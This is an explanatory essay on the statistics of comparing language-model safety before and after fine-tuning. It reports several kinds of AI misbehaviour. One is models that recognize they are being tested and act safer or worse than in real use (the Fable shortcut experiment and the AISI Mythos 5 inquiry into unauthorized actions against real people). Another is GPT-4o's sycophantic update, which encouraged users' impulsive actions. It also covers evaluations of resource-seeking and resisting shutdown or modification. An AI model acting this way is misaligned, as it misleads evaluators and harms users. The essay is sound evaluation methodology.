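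The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. If every request has m wordings, and the differences for two wordings of the same request have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five wordings per request and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 1,000 prompts then provide about as much information as 333 separate requests. The table applies this to the shared design, which has an estimated gain of four points.

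| The 1,000 prompts | ρ | Design effect | Standard error, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate requests | n/a | 1 | 0.89 | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| 200 requests, 5 wordings each | 0.5 | 3 | 1.53 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| 200 requests, 5 wordings each | 1 | 5 | 1.98 | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| 100 requests, 10 wordings each | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.08 | −0.1 to 8.1 |

In the last row, the gain is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

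The correlation in the formula is between differences, not between outcomes. All five wordings of a request might be hard for both models, while the fine-tune affects each wording differently. A single model's score would then need a large correction, but the paired comparison would need only a small one.

Repeated runs of one prompt also form a cluster. Horta Ribeiro suggests averaging the runs of each problem before calculating an interval, though he worries that this ignores the variation within each problem. That seems too pessimistic for the standard error of the overall average, since noise in the runs also spreads out the problem averages. He also suggests a bootstrap that draws whole clusters, so that all the runs or wordings of a request stay together.

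Clustering matters here because the developer wants to generalize to new requests. For a conclusion about the tested prompts alone, the method of assignment matters instead. In the split design, the tester assigns each prompt separately, so Neyman's standard error is still valid for the average over those 2,000 prompts, even if many are paraphrases.

That changes if the tester assigns all the wordings of a request to the same model. In the ten-prompt example, Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.024 from 252 possible assignments. Now suppose prompts 1 to 5 reword one request, prompts 6 to 10 reword another, and a coin flip decides which request goes to which model. Only two assignments are possible, so the p-value is 0.5.

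The tester also has to decide what counts as a group. If a developer adds the same jailbreak text to a hundred requests on different subjects, the shared text links those requests, and grouping by subject would miss that link. Groups that are too narrow make the standard error too small, but using very broad groups leaves only a few of them, which makes a clustered standard error unreliable.

### When users write the prompts

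In the live design, a user's first prompt cannot depend on which model the user was assigned, because the user has not yet seen a response. Later prompts can, because a user whose request is refused may reword it, change the subject or leave. The two groups are therefore comparable at the start but soon send different kinds of prompts.

The unit is now the user. Let Yⱼ(1) be the outcome for user j if the tuned model answers everything that user writes during the test, and Yⱼ(0) the outcome if the base model does. The outcome has to be one number per user, such as whether the user received any unsafe response. With N users,

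average effect on users = (1/N) × Σ [Yⱼ(1) − Yⱼ(0)]

Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of this quantity, which includes any effect the model has by changing what people ask or how long they stay. A developer deciding whether to release the model often wants to know this quantity, but it isn't an average of effects on prompts, because the two groups didn't send the same set of prompts.

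A developer who ignores this and compares the percentage of safe responses in each group can be badly misled. Suppose every user in the test has a harmful request and keeps rewording it until the model complies. If the base model responds safely to 50% of attempts and the tuned model to 80%, users need an average of two attempts with the base model and five with the tuned one. Every user eventually gets the harmful answer with either model, so the average effect on whether a user gets it is zero, even though the percentage of safe responses rises by 30 points.

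The percentage of safe responses can also fall when no response has become less safe. Suppose each user sends one risky prompt, which either model answers safely half the time, and nine ordinary prompts, which both models always answer safely. Then 95% of the base model's responses are safe. If people find the tuned model tiresome and send it the risky prompt but only four ordinary ones, 90% of its responses are safe.

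Randomly choosing a model for each turn of a conversation, to get more data from each user, violates the no-interference assumption. The response to the first message affects what the user writes next, and the model's input at each turn includes the whole conversation so far. Statisticians call an effect of an earlier treatment on a later outcome *carryover*. With carryover, the second turn has four potential outcomes, one for each combination of models on the two turns, and the tenth turn has 1,024.

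Experimenters deal with such large numbers of potential outcomes by assuming a rule, called an exposure mapping, that specifies which features of the assignment matter (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Imputation-based randomization tests for randomized experiments with interference*). In a conversation, the rule might give each turn only three potential outcomes: one if the tuned model answers it, one if the base model answers it after the tuned model has answered an earlier turn, and one if the base model has answered every turn up to and including this one.

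Interference also complicates Fisher's test. If the null hypothesis is that no assignment affects any outcome, the tester can still fill in the whole table. But a developer might want to test only for carryover, with the null hypothesis that the base model's outcome on a turn is the same whether or not the tuned model answered an earlier turn. For a turn that the tuned model answered, the developer has seen neither of the base model's outcomes and so cannot fill them in.

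One solution is to restrict the test to the turns and assignments for which the hypothesis specifies the outcomes, but this can leave most of the data unused. Han and colleagues instead fill in the missing outcomes with plausible values many times, run Fisher's test each time and average the p-values. If the plausible values come from a suitable distribution, the false rejection rate in a large experiment is at most twice the intended rate, and in their simulations it stayed at the intended rate.

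Keeping each user on one model for the whole test is simpler. The tester then calculates the standard error from one outcome per user and reassigns whole users in Fisher's test. Switching every user to the other model halfway through would bring back carryover, because the chatbot's saved memories and the user's habits would persist. Even when users are assigned only once, they can interfere with one another. For example, someone who finds a way around the base model's safety training might post it where users of the tuned model will read it.

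### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations before release, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

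The A/B test may well have been accurate about what it measured, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use. But people can prefer a response that is bad for them, so the average rating can rise even if some users are seriously harmed, particularly those who came to the model angry or distressed.

OpenAI also reused its outcome measure, because it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards and so trained the model partly on the same kind of rating it later used to judge the model. New prompts solve the problem when a model has learned its test set, but new users would not have solved this one because they are also likely to reward agreeable answers. The developer needs a different outcome measure, and OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

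OpenAI had tested several changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A test of one change estimates the effect of adding only that change to the old model, and the combined effect of several changes may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

The other is time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A test that lasts a few days estimates only the effect of a few days' use, so if a user's reliance on a flattering model grows over months, the test will miss most of the effect. Memory might add to this, since OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that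 memory increased it broadly.

Its planned changes included an "alpha" phase, in which users could opt in to try a model before release. This could reveal problems earlier, but the volunteers would not be a random sample of users, so their average experience may differ from everyone else's.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can take prompts from actual use and still keep them from diverging between the two groups. The method in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) cuts off a past conversation at some point and has a new model write the next response. Because the earlier part is fixed, any number of models can answer the same prompt, as in the shared design.

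OpenAI used the method to predict how the rates of different kinds of bad behavior would change with the release of GPT-5.4. OpenAI's summary of the study reports that, for categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the replayed conversations were right about the direction of change 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This is strong evidence against treating a score on deliberately difficult prompts as a forecast of what users will experience.

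Outside researchers usually cannot see a company's conversations, but OpenAI found that these researchers could make useful predictions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In its test, OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of the conversations and regenerated only the last response in each.

As OpenAI notes, replaying past conversations represents only risks that are reasonably common in current use, so a developer still needs purpose-built tests for rare and serious ones. The earlier turns also come from an older model, and some of the replayed prompts would never have arisen if the tuned model would have taken the conversation in a different direction. Because the replay stops after one response, it cannot show how a user would have reacted. It might detect a sycophantic answer, but not a slow change in the user over many conversations.

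### When the model recognizes a test

Suppose the base model is safe on 90% of prompts, both in tests and in ordinary use. The tuned model is safe on 98% of prompts when it detects a test and on 90% otherwise. It detects a test on half of the test prompts and never in ordinary use, so its test score is 94%. The developer measures the four-point gain of the running example, although the tuned model is no safer for users.

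Random assignment does not prevent this. The difference in scores really is an effect of the fine-tune, but it occurs only under test conditions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats test recognition as a question of external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it. In an A/B test, the error is

gain in test − gain in use = (tuned model's test score − its score in use) − (base model's test score − its score in use)

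If both models are three points safer in tests than in use, the errors cancel and the comparison is still correct. The comparison goes wrong when the two models differ in how often they recognize a test or in how they react to it.

A small experiment with two successive Anthropic models suggests how large this error could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave both models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model took the shortcut.

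| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra sentence | 57 | 34 | 23 |
| With the extra sentence | 53 | 7 | 46 |

One sentence doubled the apparent improvement from the older model to the newer one. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The task was also an obvious trap, so the newer model may have treated it as a possible test even without being told. The improvement in ordinary use could therefore be smaller than 23 points.

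The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, met the same difficulty in a much larger investigation. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions against real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the inquiry into the causes, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The researchers put several models through similar simulated tests. Anthropic's newer models misbehaved less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested. The researchers therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, meaning that the models more reliably acted as intended.

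Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse if it believes its surroundings are simulated, since it may conclude that nobody can get hurt. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

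Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Naming the test's correct purpose changed the results substantially in one direction, and naming an incorrect purpose changed them in the other. This may explain why a single sentence mentioning that the benchmark measured behavior had such a large effect on Fable 5.2.

It is hard to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or ask it afterward what the task was for. Järviniemi and colleagues used both methods, and for Mythos 5, asking afterward gave a much higher figure than searching the reasoning. A model may work out the purpose only when asked, or may recognize a test without writing about it.

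Discarding the runs in which a model mentioned a test can bias the comparison, because the fine-tune affects whether a model mentions one. If the tuned model does so mainly on openly harmful requests, discarding those runs leaves it with mostly ambiguous requests while the base model keeps its full set, so the two models are compared on different mixes of prompts.

A better approach is to vary the signs of a test on purpose, as peralice did, and run both models with and without them. If the gain is about the same under both conditions, recognition is less likely to be the explanation. Developers can also make tests harder to recognize. In AISI work published in April 2026, every model tested could distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked. In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, models showed signs of recognizing a test more often in traditional evaluations than in real use,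 but replaying conversations brought the rate much closer to that of real use. Replay is hardest for models that act through software tools, because another model has to invent realistic results for every file opened or command run.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking unsafe behavior in a test seriously even when the model said it was in a simulation, partly because some models say this in real use too. A safe response from a model that has recognized a test is weaker evidence, because the model might have responded differently to the same prompt from a user.

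## What evidence would support a claim about a given prompt?

To support a claim about one prompt, a developer has to run that prompt many times on both models and show that the difference in safety rates is too large to come from chance or from the judge's errors. If the developer picked the prompt out of a thousand because its results looked striking, those results are weak evidence, and the developer needs to run the prompt again.

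### How many runs does one prompt need?

Take the prompt in which a user asks for help with a burglary under the pretense of writing a novel. Suppose the base model's responses to it are unsafe 10% of the time and the tuned model's 4% of the time. The developer doesn't know these rates and wants to find out whether they differ.

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. At the usual 5% level, a test has 80% power if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 to allow for bad luck. If u₀ and u₁ are the base and tuned models' probabilities of an unsafe response, then

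runs per model = 2.8² × [u₀(1 − u₀) + u₁(1 − u₁)]/(u₀ − u₁)²

For the burglary prompt, this is 7.84 × 0.1284/0.0036, or about 280 runs of each model.

| Unsafe responses, base → tuned | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 30% → 10% | 60 |
| 10% → 4% | 280 |
| 10% → 8% | 3,200 |
| 0.9% → 0.4% | 4,000 |

Detecting a complete reversal takes very few runs. If four runs of one model are all safe and four of the other are all unsafe, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 2/70, or 0.03. Detecting a small difference between the rates of rare events takes many more runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the rates in the last row to argue that many published changes in misalignment are too small for the studies that reported them to measure.

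The developer might instead want to show only that the tuned model is safe on this prompt. Suppose 100 runs produce no unsafe response. If each run has probability p of producing an unsafe response, the chance that N runs are all safe is (1 − p)^N (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*). With p at 3%, 100 runs would still all be safe about 5% of the time, so the developer can rule out rates above about 3% but not lower ones. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs, all of them safe.

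Broadwater and Broadwater ran Qwen 2.5 7B five times on each of 5,694 safety prompts, and 4,923 of the prompts produced no unsafe responses. In a separate set of 150 runs per prompt, 16% of those 4,923 produced at least one unsafe response. The overall rate of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both sets (7.50% with five runs and 7.54% with 150), so five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but they were far too few to support a claim about any one prompt.

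With enough runs, most prompts may produce an unsafe response at least once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 74% of the harmful requests had produced one after 10,000 runs of Llama 3.1 8B. A developer should therefore claim that a prompt's unsafe rate is below a stated figure. The claim that a prompt is never unsafe is usually false, and sampling cannot prove it.

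A developer with a limited budget can give more runs to the prompts that need them. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the first five runs to predict which clean prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked riskiest accounted for 25% of the later failures. Picking the clean prompts most similar to ones that had already failed did nearly as well. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops running a prompt once the estimate of its success rate is precise enough. It stops less readily when the measured rate is below 1%, so that rare events have a chance to occur. In tests with 200 prompts and ten planned runs each, it cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97% with little effect on the overall score. Cuts that large are possible because the target was the overall score, whereas even all ten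 runs would be too few to draw any conclusion about the burglary prompt.

### How the judge's errors enter

Suppose the judge catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, whichever model wrote them. The measured rates on the burglary prompt are then 9.8% and 5.1% instead of the true 10% and 4%. The difference shrinks from 6 percentage points to 4.7, and the developer needs about 490 runs per model instead of 280.

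Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same for both models. That is only partly right. The false flags on safe responses add about the same amount to both rates, but the missed unsafe responses make every real difference look smaller. If the developer knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

true unsafe rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate)/(detection rate − false-flag rate)

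*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an equivalent correction, along with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the error rates.

Judge errors that differ between the models are much more dangerous, because they can make it look as if there is an effect when there is none. Suppose both models respond unsafely to the burglary prompt 10% of the time, but the tuned model surrounds its unsafe answers with warnings, and the judge catches only 40% of those. The measured rates are 9.8% and 5.8%, an apparent gain of four points. More runs would only make the developer more confident in this false gain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that a judge's overall accuracy is the wrong thing to check, since the bias depends on how its errors differ between the two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026)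 similarly notes that a correction that works for one model may not work for the other.

The best check is to have people label a random sample of responses from each model without knowing which model wrote them, and to work out the judge's error rates separately. These errors can be large: Broadwater and Broadwater's judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses. Larsen found that a judge can also label identical text inconsistently.

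### From one prompt to a thousand

If a fine-tune changes nothing and the developer tests each of 1,000 prompts at the 5% level, about 50 will show a significant difference by chance. About 25 of these will look worse and 25 better, so a developer who reported only one group could make the fine-tune seem harmful or helpful.

Now suppose the fine-tune leaves 900 prompts unchanged and worsens 100, raising their unsafe rate from 4% to 10%. The developer runs every prompt 280 times on each model. The table gives the expected results of four ways of deciding which prompts to flag.

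| Rule for flagging a prompt | Unchanged prompts flagged | Worsened prompts flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value below 0.05 | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| p-value below 0.05/1,000 | 0 | 10 | under 1% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 5 | 51 | 9% |
| p-value below 0.05, then again in 280 fresh runs | 1 | 64 | 2% |

The second rule is the Bonferroni correction, applied earlier to ten checkpoints. Here it misses nine out of ten worsened prompts.

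The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flagged prompts that are false alarms. It is usually the better thing to control for a developer who will read every flagged prompt. To control it at 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/1,000 × 10%. It then flags the k prompts with the smallest p-values. Here k is about 56, so the cutoff is 0.0056. The cutoff is more lenient when the fine-tune really changed more prompts.

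The fresh runs in the last row do best because a difference due to chance rarely appears twice on the same prompt in the same direction. They add 70,000 runs to the original 560,000. The developer has to judge each prompt on the new runs alone, because combining them with the old ones would keep some of the chance difference that got the prompt flagged.

Fresh runs also give an unbiased estimate of how much a prompt worsened. With only 20 runs per model, a difference has to be about 16 points to be significant, so a prompt that worsened by 6 points can be flagged only if chance makes the measured difference more than two and a half times the true one.

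Differences between whole models can fail to repeat too. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports two gaps between successive model versions, each based on a single run of the older model. Only one of the two gaps held in a second round of runs, which was planned in advance and carried out about a day later.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for patterns in other models' behavior, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. When the searching model relied on its own judgment, between 40% and 95% of the patterns it reported were false, depending on the method. The researchers then reserved half of the queries for testing the proposed patterns on new responses and applied a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This reduced the false share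 to about their 10% target, but it also led to 36% fewer true discoveries.

This version replaces p-values with *e-values*. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money a gambler has after betting a dollar against the null at fair odds. Just as the gambler can bet that money again on the next batch of runs, a tester can multiply the e-values from successive batches and keep running a suspicious prompt for as long as seems useful. Extending the test this way with ordinary p-values would produce too many false alarms. The guarantee also holds however the prompts' results are correlated, which helps when many prompts are paraphrases of each other.

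Testing kinds of prompts instead of single prompts reduces the number of tests and gives each one more data. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) group related prompts and have one model propose a difference between the original and modified models in each group. Another model then tries to tell their responses to held-out prompts apart using that description. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 proposed differences passed this test on prompts about personality and values. About 10 of 50 passed on prompts asking for text about people and other named subjects, where the modified model tended to be vaguer and less accurate. Finding no differences on one set of prompts and plausible ones on another makes the method more credible than one that always finds something, though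 Pope and colleagues warn that it may miss rare failures.

### Partial pooling

A developer who can afford only 20 runs per model on each prompt will get very noisy estimates. Suppose the average effect is a gain of 4 points, but one prompt appears to have become 16 points less safe. Taking the 16 points at face value ignores the other 999 prompts, and using the average ignores the prompt's own runs. *Partial pooling* combines them:

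pooled estimate = average effect + w × (prompt's own estimate − average effect)

w = variance of true effects/(variance of true effects + variance due to chance)

With 20 runs per model and unsafe rates like those of the burglary prompt, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 8 points from chance alone. The developer can estimate the variance of the true effects by subtracting this chance variance from the variance of the 1,000 estimates. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 6 points, w is 36/(36 + 64), or 0.36. The pooled estimate for the suspicious prompt is then 4 − 0.36 × 20, a loss of about 3 points. With 280 runs per model, w would be about 0.89, and the pooled estimate would be a loss of about 14 points.

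The subtraction is possible only with more than one run per prompt.

Partial pooling is useful for ranking prompts for further runs, but it can't reliably rule out a problem with any one of them. If the fine-tune made the model fail completely on one prompt and had no effect on the rest, the formula would still pull that prompt's estimate toward the average. Pooling within categories helps, because the estimate for a self-harm prompt then moves toward the average for self-harm prompts. Pilditch recommends defining such groups by every factor likely to affect performance, but warns that narrower groups need more data. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) instead estimates a range of plausible failure rates for each prompt from that prompt's runs alone. This is safer for a prompt the developer particularly cares about, provided it gets enough runs.

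### "No worsening found"

Even if 20 runs of the burglary prompt on each model show no significant difference, the tuned model could still be 10 points less safe on that prompt. To claim that the tuned model is no less safe on it, the developer has to say how large a drop in safety would matter.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Before collecting any data, the developer chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still count as "the same". After collecting the data, the developer computes the 95% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the test supports *equivalence*. If the developer cares only about losses, the interval only has to lie above minus the margin, which supports *non-inferiority*.

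Suppose both models are unsafe on 4% of runs, and the developer wants to show that the tuned model is at most 2 points worse. An 80% chance of success takes about 1,500 runs per model. Showing this for every one of 1,000 prompts takes far more runs, because the claim fails if even one prompt fails the test by chance. An 80% chance that all of them pass takes about 5,800 runs per prompt on each model, or nearly 12 million runs in total.

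A claim about the share of worsened prompts is more realistic. If 100 prompts drawn at random from a category all pass the test, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the category worsened by more than the margin. The calculation is the same as for 100 clean runs.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studied how safety scores change when developers put different software around a model. It used an equivalence margin of 2 points, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of 12 comparisons met this standard. One method's overall effect was statistically significant but also small enough to count as equivalent, which means the effect was probably real but too small to matter.

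A tester must set the equivalence margin before looking at the data. Reporting the narrowest margin that would have passed the test still rules out larger effects, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does not call such a result equivalence. It reports one of its own comparisons as inconclusive because the bound was so wide.

### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan's study combines several of these checks. He deliberately made two small open models less safe and asked how much damage his test could detect. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not.

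The test has three sets of questions. Thirty questions ask whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task requires, and thirty ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions has six paraphrases, and Kaplan treats the question, not the paraphrase, as the unit. The third set has 35 plainly harmful requests with no paraphrases. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, labels each reply.

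To damage the models by known amounts, Kaplan trained them on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He compared each version with one trained on correct answers to the same questions, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 with reasoning off, although Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance.

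Every version answered every question twice, so each version can be compared with itself. The method comes from Kaplan's earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which points out that the expected difference between two samples of one model is exactly zero for any judge, however biased. Across 40 versions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest set. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions on that set, the number expected by chance, and for 1 and 0 versions on the other two sets.

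This is a good check on the error bars, but it cannot detect whether the judge treats two models differently, because both samples come from the same model. Kaplan's finding that the judge contributed only 2 to 16% of the noise doesn't rule out such a bias either. He measured that by labeling the same replies twice, so a judge that made the same mistake both times would appear consistent.

Kaplan then calculated the smallest shift that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting. The table gives the range of these minimums, in percentage points, for comparisons where he found little or no shift.

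| | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

Most of these comparisons would probably have missed the four-point gain in the running example. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions.

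In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested Qwen on seven dimensions of behavior. After Qwen was trained on entirely harmful answers, its overall score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to 2.4, so the test detected no change. But its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second result was borderline. Because Kaplan had chosen these two dimensions for their large shifts, he wrote new questions for both. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal on retesting, just as a flagged prompt usually looks less bad in fresh runs.

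The most surprising result came from switching Qwen's reasoning off. The first three rows of the table show the percentage-point change in acceptable answers. The last two rows show the percentage of harmful answers to medical questions that were not in the training data.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
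| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct answers, but it was 30 points worse with reasoning off. The medical figures are underestimates, because the judge flagged only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

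A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment with the 75% version, the loss was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. Meaningless filler of the same length also seemed to hide some of the shift, but less than real reasoning did. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that reasoning may also restore the effect of its original safety training. The loss shrank partly because reasoning made every version safer, leaving less room for differences. A claim about a given prompt therefore has to specify the tuned model's reasoning setting, because a result with reasoning on may not hold for a user who has it off.

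When Kaplan finds no shift, he reports a bound on how large it could be. With reasoning on, the 75% version was within 2.9 points of the correct-answer version on self-interest. With reasoning off, the bound for the 25% version was 9.2 points, so a loss of 5 points was still quite possible. Kaplan acknowledges that he did not fix his five-point reference before measuring, so these bounds rule out larger shifts but don't establish that the versions are equivalent. The 2.9-point bound also understates the uncertainty, because those two versions ran on different servers, and scores for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

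The study covers two small models, and most versions come from a single training run. It measures the average over a set of questions. Each question had six paraphrases, sampled twice each, so it got only 12 replies per version. That is too few to tell which questions got worse unless the change was very large.

### Limiting the number of worsened prompts during training

A developer could also try to prevent fine-tuning from worsening the model's responses to individual prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) note in *Beyond Average Safety* that many training methods protect safety only on average. They take a set of safety prompts, each with a reference answer such as a refusal, and define a prompt's degradation as the fall in the logarithm of that answer's probability. A degradation of 1 means that the reference answer is about 37% as likely as before.

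A limit on the mean degradation can hold while a substantial share of prompts degrade badly. Suppose the limit is 0.1, and count a prompt as badly degraded if it degrades by more than 1. If 9% of prompts degrade by 1.1 and the rest don't degrade at all, the mean is 0.099, which is within the limit. The same construction works for any share below 10%, which is the limit divided by the threshold for bad degradation.

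The proof assumes that no prompt improves. Under that assumption, the mean degradation limits how many prompts can degrade by a large amount. For example, if 10% of prompts degraded by more than 1, the mean would exceed 0.1. In real fine-tuning, the mean sets no such limit because improvements on some prompts can offset the damage to others, as they do when Neyman's null is true and Fisher's is false.

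Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the number of degraded prompts directly. In their main experiments, at most 5% of the safety prompts may degrade by more than 0.1. Training works by small adjustments, and a count that jumps whenever a prompt crosses the threshold gives no guidance about which way to adjust. They replace it with a penalty that rises steadily and is never less than the count:

penalty for a prompt = max(0, 1 + 10 × (degradation − 0.1))

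A prompt at the threshold has a penalty of 1 and a worse one has a higher penalty, so if the average penalty is at most 0.05, at most 5% of prompts are over the threshold. At each step, the method makes the ordinary training adjustment, corrected only as much as needed to stay within the limit. The guarantee is only approximate in practice, because each step uses a small sample of the safety prompts.

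They tested the method on three models and three tasks, using training data that was half harmful, and compared it with plain fine-tuning and seven other defenses. The table shows four of the results for Qwen 3.5 4B trained on math problems. The harmful percentage was measured on 700 new harmful prompts.

| | Harmful responses | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 35.0% | 17.0% |
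| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The method kept harm close to its starting level while the model still learned some math, whereas with AsFT harm stayed low but the model learned nothing. The method did less well on the most harmful responses, which it was designed to control. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the 90th percentile of the harm score was higher after training than before on all three tasks, and higher than with two of the rival defenses.

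The method controls the likelihood of fixed reference answers on a training set, which is different from safety on a new prompt. A reference refusal can become less likely because the model now refuses in different words, or it can stay just as likely while an unsafe answer becomes more likely. The evaluation also reports how harmful each model's responses are overall, not how many prompts got worse responses.

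### What a test report would list

This invented report, based on the shared design, is an example of what a developer could publish alongside the average. Half of the 1,000 prompts are openly harmful and half are ambiguous, and each model is run 280 times on each prompt. The developer chose a margin of 2 points in advance and counts a prompt as improved or worsened only if new runs confirmed the change.

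| | Openly harmful | Ambiguous | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, base → tuned | 85% → 99% | 95% → 89% | 90% → 94% |
| Improved | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Worsened | 2 | 70 | 72 |
| No more than 2 points worse | 330 | 360 | 690 |
| Undecided | 48 | 60 | 108 |
| Confirmed changes when comparing the base model with itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The category rates alone would have shown that some ambiguous prompts got worse. The counts also show how many the developer can identify, and a list of the 72 would let someone read the responses and look for a common cause. Without the undecided row, a reader would assume that those prompts were fine. The last row shows the result of applying the same procedure, including the judge, to two sets of base-model runs. If it had been 40, most of the 72 would be suspect.

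The report should also give the model versions, the temperature and reasoning settings, how the developer chose the prompts, and the judge's error rates for each model. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply so that a better judge can score it later. For a prompt in the worsened row, the most useful entry is the pair of unsafe-reply rates with their intervals, such as 4% before the fine-tune and 10% after.
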